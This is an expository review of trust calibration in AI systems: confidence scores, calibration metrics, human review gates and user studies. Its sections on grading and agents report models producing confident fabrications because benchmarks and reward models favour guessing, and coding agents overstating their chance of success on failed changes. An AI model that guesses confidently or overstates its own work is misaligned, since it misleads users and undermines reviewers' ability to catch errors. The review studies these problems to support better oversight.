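# How confidence signals, human review gates and override logs shape trust in AI systems

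## What calibrated trust means

Trust in a system is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right in the case at hand. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Its researchers began with autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, where operators sometimes left a failing machine in control and sometimes refused to use one that worked well. People who work with AI systems make the same mistakes when they accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones.

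Suppose a dermatologist is looking at a photograph of a mole and an image classifier's output, which gives a melanoma score of 98 out of 100. A heat map of the pixels that drove the score overlaps by 90% with an expert's outline of the mole. But the reliability score, which measures how familiar the photograph is to the classifier given its training images, is only 11 out of 100. The dermatologist risks a needless operation on her patient if she accepts a wrong output, and a missed cancer if she rejects a correct one. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed displays of this kind to 418 members of the UK public in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*.

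Three design features could help her. A confidence signal is any number, phrase or display that shows the user how sure the system is, such as the scores on her screen. A review gate stops the process until a person approves, changes or rejects an output, as when hospital software cannot book the operation until she signs. An override log records the system's output, her decision, her reason and the outcome, if it is known.

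### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent (a machine or another person) will help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or acting on an output, whatever the person feels about it. Lee and See connect the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on, or finds that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Trust therefore "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance" (Lee and See, 2004). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds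 that a person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) ties it to a contract, a statement of what the system should do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can fulfill it. The dermatologist's classifier might be trustworthy to a contract to tell melanomas from harmless moles in sharp photographs, but not to one that covers blurred photographs.

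Their second idea is warranted trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. If trust is warranted, changing the system's ability to keep the contract would change the person's trust too. A doctor who trusts a classifier because the vendor's brochure looked professional would trust it just as much if it got worse. Her trust is unwarranted even if the classifier is excellent and her level of trust is right by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) concludes that trust can be appropriate, in the sense of fitting the system, without being warranted.

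Overreliance is accepting outputs that are wrong, and underreliance is rejecting outputs that are right. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called roughly the same two errors misuse and disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which they trace to designers who forget how rare the event being detected is. They also blame designers and managers for what they call abuse, which is automating a function without regard for how that affects the performance of the people who still work with the system.

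*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as a person's tendency to defer to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. Ventura and colleagues divide the resulting errors into commission, where the person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission, where she misses something important because the system did not flag it. One accepted error does not prove the bias, because the dermatologist might have misread the same mole without the system.

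### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe poor calibration as one of three ways trust can fail to fit a system. They use "calibration" narrowly, to mean the match between how much a person trusts the system and how capable it is. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.

Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose the classifier is right on 99% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones, but the dermatologist's confidence in it drops only from 82% to 78% when the picture is blurred. Her trust may be about right on average, but its resolution is poor because a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

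Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, she trusts each function separately, so she might trust the melanoma score but not the heat map. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows the system's capability as it changes, for example when a new camera or a new group of patients affects how well it works. People do not naturally adjust their trust this closely. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues, summarises earlier experiments in which trust at one moment strongly predicted trust at the next, failures changed trust more than successes did, and trust could lag well behind a change in the system. Most of those experiments used systems of constant reliability, so they probably understate how hard it is to keep up with a system whose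 reliability changes.

Trust that fits the case at hand therefore needs resolution and specificity as well as the right average level.

### A calibrated model and a calibrated user

In machine learning, "calibration" has a separate meaning. Model calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a classifier attaches "70%" to a hundred outputs and seventy of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Expected calibration error is a common one-number summary of the mismatch across levels. Model calibration is a property of the model alone and doesn't depend on whether anyone sees its outputs.

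Marusich and colleagues state that confidence measures help people calibrate trust only if accurate measures exist and people can use them effectively. Better modelling can meet the first requirement, but the second depends on the user. If a system marks half its outputs 95% and the other half 65%, and is right exactly that often, a user who ignores the marks and accepts the same share of both groups gains nothing from the model's calibration. A user's trust can also be well calibrated when the model's confidence scores are not. A system might print 99% next to every output, but an experienced user might have learned that it fails on blurred pictures and trust it accordingly.

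### Four outcomes

To find out whether a person relies on a system well, a researcher needs to know whether each output was correct and whether the person accepted it. The designer wants people to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, turn these counts into rates with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The signal, for them, is correct advice. The hit rate is the share of right outputs that the person accepts. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong outputs that she accepts, so a false alarm is a missed error, and the catch rate is one minus the false-alarm rate. Discrimination, written d′, measures how well she tells the two kinds apart:

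d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means that she accepts wrong outputs as often as right ones. The response bias c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z-values, measures how willing she is to accept advice regardless of its quality. It is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to reject it.

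Now take a system that is right in 90 of 100 cases, and compare four people who use it.

| User | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts 90 at random (average) | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Accepts 90, with some discrimination | 84 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 93% | 60% |
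| Accepts exactly the right 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% |

Three of the four users accept 90% of the outputs of a system that is right 90% of the time, so their acceptance rates match its accuracy exactly. But in 100 outputs, the user who picks at random catches, on average, one of the ten errors and rejects nine correct outputs. Her d′ is zero, and she makes fewer right calls (82) than the user who accepts everything without reading (90). The user with some discrimination catches four errors and has a d′ of about 1.25. Acceptance rates don't show these differences in how well the three users tell correct outputs from errors. Likewise, when a developer approves nearly every command a coding agent proposes, the approval rate doesn't show how well the developer can spot bad commands.

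Matching the system's average accuracy is therefore not enough. The random user's acceptances also fail a case-by-case version of Jacovi and colleagues' test, because her choices would stay the same if a different ten outputs were wrong.

Advice counted as "accepted" may match what the person would have decided alone. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a two-step procedure, in which people answer, see the AI's advice and may then revise. This lets researchers focus on cases where the first answer differed from the advice. When the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer. When the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

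Berger and colleagues have the broadest figures on disagreements between people and AI. They pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer and colonoscopy diagnosis to deepfakes, fake hotel reviews and predictions of rearrest. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. When a person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the person adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the person kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. These figures give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a response bias of about +0.6, meaning that people resisted advice in general, and resisted bad advice only slightly more than good advice. The datasets differed a good deal, and the advice was mostly a label or a probability, so the results may not apply to someone reading a page of fluent prose from a language model.

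### What a trust score leaves out

In many studies, researchers ask people how much they trust a system and treat a higher answer, or one closer to the system's accuracy, as success. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected subjective ratings of some kind. The reviewers object that a person can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with her, so her rating doesn't show what she does when it is wrong.

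Lee and See report similar evidence from a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire for complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Choosing monitors for their low scores would therefore have selected the people who missed more failures.

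Asking about each case separately is better, but it does not fully solve the problem. Ventura and colleagues had participants judge 15 skin-lesion predictions one by one, rating their trust in each, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The participants barely distinguished the three, so it is hard to know what a "trust" rating measured. Their judgments also did not come to match the system's real performance more closely, though 15 cases gave them little chance to learn. Statements of intent have a similar weakness. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a literature-review tool with mandatory human checkpoints, and 22 of the 63 people who tried it said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. That is worrying, but the survey did not measure how many errors those 22 would have let through.

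A more ambitious approach measures trust and trustworthiness on the same scale and subtracts one from the other. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that does this during a conversation. It computes a trust score between 0 and 1 from the user's acceptances and ratings, and a trustworthiness score from events that a hidden observer enters. If trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a small threshold, the software classifies the result as over-trust and shows a warning. If trust is lower by the same margin, it classifies the result as under-trust.

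All 15 test sessions began in under-trust. The researchers had set the system's starting trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general benchmark, while participants' starting trust averaged 0.658. In one legal session, the observer then injected a flaw, and the trustworthiness score fell to 0.730. The participant's trust did not change at that step, so the gap between trust and trustworthiness shrank from −0.267 to −0.072. Measured calibration had improved because the system had got worse and she had not reacted, and at the next step her trust rose.

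Across all sessions, the human score did not change after 16 of 25 such degradations. Ding and colleagues conclude that the gap shows only that two estimates disagree, not which one is wrong, and they want the next version to keep the evidence behind each number. Their study is small, hidden researchers steered it, and its formulas use hand-picked values, so it is better evidence about the instrument than about users. But the instrument's flaw is general. The random user in the table could score 0.9 for trust and 0.9 for trustworthiness, a gap of zero, and still miss nine errors in ten.

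### Average accuracy and chosen errors

Even final accuracy, the measure that 16 of the 22 experiments used, can improve while people get worse at stopping errors. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of a person who decides first and then sees advice. Write p for the person's accuracy alone, a for the system's, and let H and F be the hit and false-alarm rates on disagreements:

accuracy = p·a + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)·a·H

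The terms cover the cases where the person and the system are both right, where she rightly rejects its advice, and where she rightly accepts it. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With the pooled rates from the ten datasets (H = 0.34, F = 0.20), she ends up right in 84.5% of cases and stops 64% of the system's errors. Suppose she is then persuaded to take more advice but doesn't learn to tell good advice from bad, so that H rises to 0.80 and F to 0.66. Her d′ stays the same, her accuracy rises to 89.1%, and the share of the system's errors that she stops falls to 27%.

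Real data show a similar pattern. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides when they disagree. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, partly because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a clinic whose errors occur by chance.

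Calibrated trust may serve people badly if somebody is choosing which errors they see. Exploitability is how much harm an actor can cause by choosing which bad output a person sees and how to present it. The evidence on confidence signals, review gates and override logs therefore has to show whether they help people stop wrong outputs chosen by such an actor, as well as those that occur by chance.

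## Whether an AI system's confidence matches its accuracy

A confidence signal helps a user only if it tends to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. The signal may come from the model's output probabilities, a percentage or phrase that the model generates with its answer, the agreement among repeated answers, or a separate estimator trained on past successes and failures. These sources measure different things, and some require much more computation than others.

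### Where the signal comes from

Classifiers and language models compute probabilities as they produce an output. A skin-lesion classifier assigns one to each diagnosis, and a language model assigns one to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Reading these probabilities takes almost no extra computation but requires access to the model's internals. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often withhold that access from customers who use their models over the internet. In free text, the probability also depends on wording. "He died in 1871" and "The year of his death was 1871" make the same claim, but the model splits its probability between them, so each sentence can have a low probability even when the model puts nearly all its probability on that date.

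A user can instead ask a language model for a percentage. This works with any model and adds only a few words of output, but the percentage is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper in favour of a rival kind of model, argues that language models learn how people express confidence, not how often those people are right. Small models fit that description. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

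Asking a model the same question several times gives another signal of its confidence. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model that lacks a fact often gives incompatible answers on different runs. It might date the same death to 1871 on one run and 1868 on the next. Agreement between runs measures how stable an answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong, for example when the model's training text repeats a popular misconception.

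Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple rule for when a system should decline to answer, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and then compares the two answers, and the system declines to answer if they conflict. With GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The remaining errors got through because the two answers seemed to agree. The procedure takes three calls to the model instead of one.

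A trained estimator learns to predict success from earlier attempts with known outcomes. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) built one for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a file editor. The estimator collects confidence signals throughout the agent's run, summarises how they change, and passes the summary to a simple statistical model. They report that it beat strong alternatives on eight benchmarks. The main drawback is that someone has to label which earlier runs succeeded.

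### Calibration and discrimination

To compute expected calibration error, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

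Suppose a system gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 for the first group and zero for the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. All of this seemingly small error comes from the 90% answers, which a user has least reason to check. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

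Suppose another system gives the same 100 answers and prints 70% next to every one. Seventy of them are right, so the system is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero. But because the scores are all the same, they don't help the user decide which answers to check.

This system lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones, which d′ measures in a human user. Researchers usually measure a confidence signal's discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

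The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better, but a poor score does not show which of the two properties is poor.

| Confidence printed on the same 100 answers | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Errors found by checking the 50 lowest-rated answers |
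|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on half, 60% on half | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 | 20 of 30 |
| The same halves, relabelled 80% and 60% | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 | 20 of 30 |
| 70% on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 15 of 30, on average |

Relabelling removes the calibration error, but a user who skips the higher-rated half still misses the same ten errors. Although the first system has the worst calibration in the table, it is more useful for deciding what to check than the one that always prints 70%.

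### Why models come out overconfident

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers had become more accurate but worse calibrated. The average confidence of a five-layer network from 1998 closely matched its accuracy on a standard set of images, while a modern 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. Larger networks and weaker regularisation (the penalties that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely) were associated with worse calibration, though the researchers could not prove a cause.

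One explanation for overconfidence in large neural networks is the way they are trained. Training minimises a loss that falls as the network puts more probability on the correct label. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident about those images. On new images, this extra confidence is often misplaced. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same images rose.

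Temperature scaling, the remedy they recommended, divides a classifier's raw score for each label by the same number, T, before converting the scores to probabilities. If two labels score 4 and 0, the top label gets a probability of 98% without scaling. With T = 2, the scores become 2 and 0, and the top label's probability falls to 88%.

The engineer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled examples that the network did not train on. On the 110-layer network, this cut the expected calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. The top label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With only two labels, the ranking of cases by confidence does not change either, so the method improves calibration but not discrimination.

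In pretraining, language models learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why this tends to produce a basic kind of calibration. If scaling a group of the model's probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, training will tend to make that change. They reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely match its accuracy, but the match is worse after reinforcement learning.

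A pretrained model can be calibrated and still make false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to invent at least 20% of birthdays. The model cannot infer a missing date from a pattern, but it still has to generate something plausible.

Post-training then shapes the model's answers, partly through human ratings, and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how the reward model, which stands in for the raters during training, learns this preference, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Post-training damages some confidence signals more than others. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites 2023 work in which post-trained models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their output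 probabilities, though it was still too high when researchers simply asked for it.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for much of the remaining problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by declining, so it scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 graded this way. Their 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declined and made far fewer errors. Developers use scores like these to choose training data and methods, which favors models that guess instead of admitting uncertainty.

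The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by the positive number 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats declining exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which means a threshold of 80%, to grade products that search a collection of documents before answering. The products get no warning of the penalty, so their scores reflect how readily they decline by default.

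In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without the two-answer check. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the check lowered every model's score, and Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave the check out. When the question included a stated penalty of 1, the check raised all four scores, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

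In the same experiment, the models were overconfident without the check. They declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 9, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 90%, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 90% of the answers given were right.

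The incentive argument is convincing but limited. The experiment shows that better grading would reward a known fix, but it does not test whether models developed under such grading become better calibrated. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a model that stops guessing when told the penalty may start again in ordinary use.

### Stated confidence in recent models

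ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured stated confidence directly. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished questions, each with four options, and asked for a probability with every answer. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

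Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and always says 25%. A perfectly calibrated model can also do worse than this: one that is right half the time and always says 50% scores 0.25. But no calibrated signal can score worse than 0.25, so Flash-Lite's result shows serious miscalibration.

Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and more reasoning generally helped. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at its standard one. A recent release did not guarantee a good score, since Flash-Lite did poorly despite being among Google's newest models in the test.

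A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models handled these fairly well, mostly giving a probability of 25%. The better models were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Flash-Lite did worse on questions that looked answerable, and was severely overconfident when asked for an exact word from a well-known book or the outcome of a physical scenario. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. A user who relies on a model to flag unfamiliar questions may therefore be warned about a practically unanswerable question but not about a misremembered quotation.

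Research mathematics is a harder test, because nobody has the answers in advance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to be able to prove or disprove. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.714, well above chance. The choice of problems probably made ranking harder, since it left out those the model had rated as hopeless. AUROC measures how well the ratings separated the conjectures the model solved from those it didn't, not whether the probabilities themselves were accurate.

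### One number for many steps

An agent that fixes a software fault may read dozens of files, edit several and run commands. If the task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each has an independent 95% chance of success, the agent will complete it only about 36% of the time. A display showing 95% at every step could be perfectly calibrated for each step and still badly mislead users about the agent's chance of completing the task.

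Real agents can recover from mistakes, so multiplying the success probabilities of each step can be too pessimistic. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also points out that a long task may have many valid routes, so it is not always clear whether a given step was correct. It proposes that the number shown at each step should be the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Researchers can check that number against whether the task succeeded.

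The confidence of the coding agents tested so far matches their accuracy poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that typically involve several files. They also used the same model, in separate runs, to estimate the chance of success before and after each attempt. Before the attempt, the model had only the task and the existing code. Afterwards, it also had the proposed change.

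| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three models were far too confident, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. Estimates made after the work was finished seemed to separate them even less well, perhaps because a plausible-looking change raises confidence. In one task, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the attempt to 82% after it, but the change failed. With only 100 tasks per model, the before-and-after differences are not statistically significant.

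Estimates made partway through the work were no more helpful. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, passing the true success rate of 27%. Kaddour and colleagues found that the averages for successful and failing runs stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout, so a developer who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped both kinds at similar rates.

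Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the change was correct, improved calibration somewhat. For one library-software task, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a faulty one-line change was correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and estimated 25%. Across all tasks, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, while the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad changes, so the bug-hunting instruction lowered its confidence without making it better at distinguishing the two. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on the bad changes, which would be an improvement if it holds up in a larger sample.

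### Whether calibration carries over to a user's own cases

A vendor's calibration figure describes the cases in the vendor's test, and most of the evidence suggests that it may not hold for a buyer whose cases differ. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data differed from the training data. Guo and colleagues state that they assume the examples used to choose T come from the same distribution as the cases the system will later handle. The calibration of recent language models also differs between kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench*, whereas the previous version, Opus 4.5, overestimated its success on coding tasks by 34 percentage points.

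Calibration can fail even when a signal separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. The relabelled system in the first table marks half its answers 80% and the other half 60%. It gives the higher label to four in seven right answers and one in three wrong ones. Suppose those proportions hold, but a hospital's patients become harder to diagnose and the share of right answers falls from 70% to 40%. The answers marked 80% are now right about 53% of the time, and those marked 60% about 30%.

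The hospital can re-estimate the figures from its own cases. If staff find out which answers were right, they can replace 80% with 53% and 60% with 30%, and the labels will match the system's accuracy again. An override log that includes outcomes could supply the data, but precise estimates need many cases. If 40 of 50 answers in a group are right, the margin of error around 80% is about 11 percentage points either way, and narrowing it to 3 points takes nearly 700 answers.

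Recalibrating a model's confidence estimates does not necessarily make them better at separating good changes from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from a model's scores to the observed outcomes, to GPT's estimates after each attempt. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But an increasing curve leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so their AUROC stays at 0.58. Because the estimates separate good changes from bad ones so weakly, most of the corrected values must be fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%. They accurately show a developer that most changes fail, but are very little help in finding the ones that work.

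So the reply answers the objection about calibration if the user has enough checked cases and later cases resemble them. Later cases may differ if the vendor replaces the model or if somebody deliberately chooses which cases the user sees.

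## How people respond to confidence signals

Accurate confidence signals are supposed to calibrate users' trust and so improve their decisions. For this to work, users have to notice the signal, interpret it correctly and act on it. They also have to know something the system doesn't, or they will have no better answer when they reject the system's.

### Noticing the signal

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that chat products do not usually show the language model's output probabilities, so people judge an answer's reliability from its wording.

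People may not respond to a confidence score even when it is on the screen. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to answer two-option questions by moving a slider, with the distance from the middle showing how sure they were. The researchers then marked the advice and its confidence on the same slider. Depending on the task, people adjusted their answer in 35% to 56% of cases. Some people who left the slider alone may have considered the advice and dismissed it, so these figures don't measure how many people failed to notice it.

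What users learn beforehand may also matter. Ventura and colleagues showed every participant a reliability score with each skin-lesion prediction, but varied the introduction to the system. Only one of the five introductions reliably affected how well people's case-by-case ratings matched the system's performance. It warned that a small rotation, some blurring or a change in brightness could alter the output a great deal. Which 15 cases a participant saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Since everyone saw the reliability score, the experiment can't isolate the score's own effect.

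### Reading uncertainty in words

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a model's prose conveys its uncertainty to people. They used exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old models. For each answer, they calculated the model's confidence from its output probabilities. They then showed 122 people the questions with the models' answers and ordinary explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

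The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only about half the time. People who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would therefore look overconfident, but that doesn't explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

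In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", about nine words. People became more confident as the explanations got longer, but no better at recognising errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

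People's confidence in an answer was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". To simulate a model whose wording matches its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues selected the existing responses in which a low-confidence answer happened to come with "I am not sure", a high-confidence answer with "I am sure", and so on. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than those based on ordinary explanations.

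Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Few participants knew enough about the subjects to improve on an answer they doubted.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

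| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages all differ by multiples of four, so each is probably based on about 25 judgments, and the order of phrases with similar percentages may be due to chance. The gap between the doubtful phrases and the others is too large to be chance. People treated "I'm not completely sure" almost as a reason to discard the answer. If a model used that phrase whenever it had a 70% chance of being right, people would reject many correct answers.

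Whether a hedge is personal or impersonal may also matter. In an experiment with medical questions, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

### Acting on the signal without gaining from it

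*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested numerical confidence signals. Seventy-two online workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many people out of ten with that attribute earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, they made predictions for 40 more. In each case, they gave an answer and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Half the workers also saw the model's confidence, given as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. These numbers were well calibrated.

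Workers who saw the model's confidence scores used its predictions more often when its confidence was above 80%, while workers who did not see the scores used its predictions about equally often at every confidence level. This held even when workers had to decide whether to hand the case to the model before seeing its prediction. But the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers.

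The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both the workers and the model. When the model was confident, the workers had usually reached the same answer, so the confidence score could change few decisions. When the model was unsure, the workers were unsure too, and their answers were no better than the model's. On average, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level.

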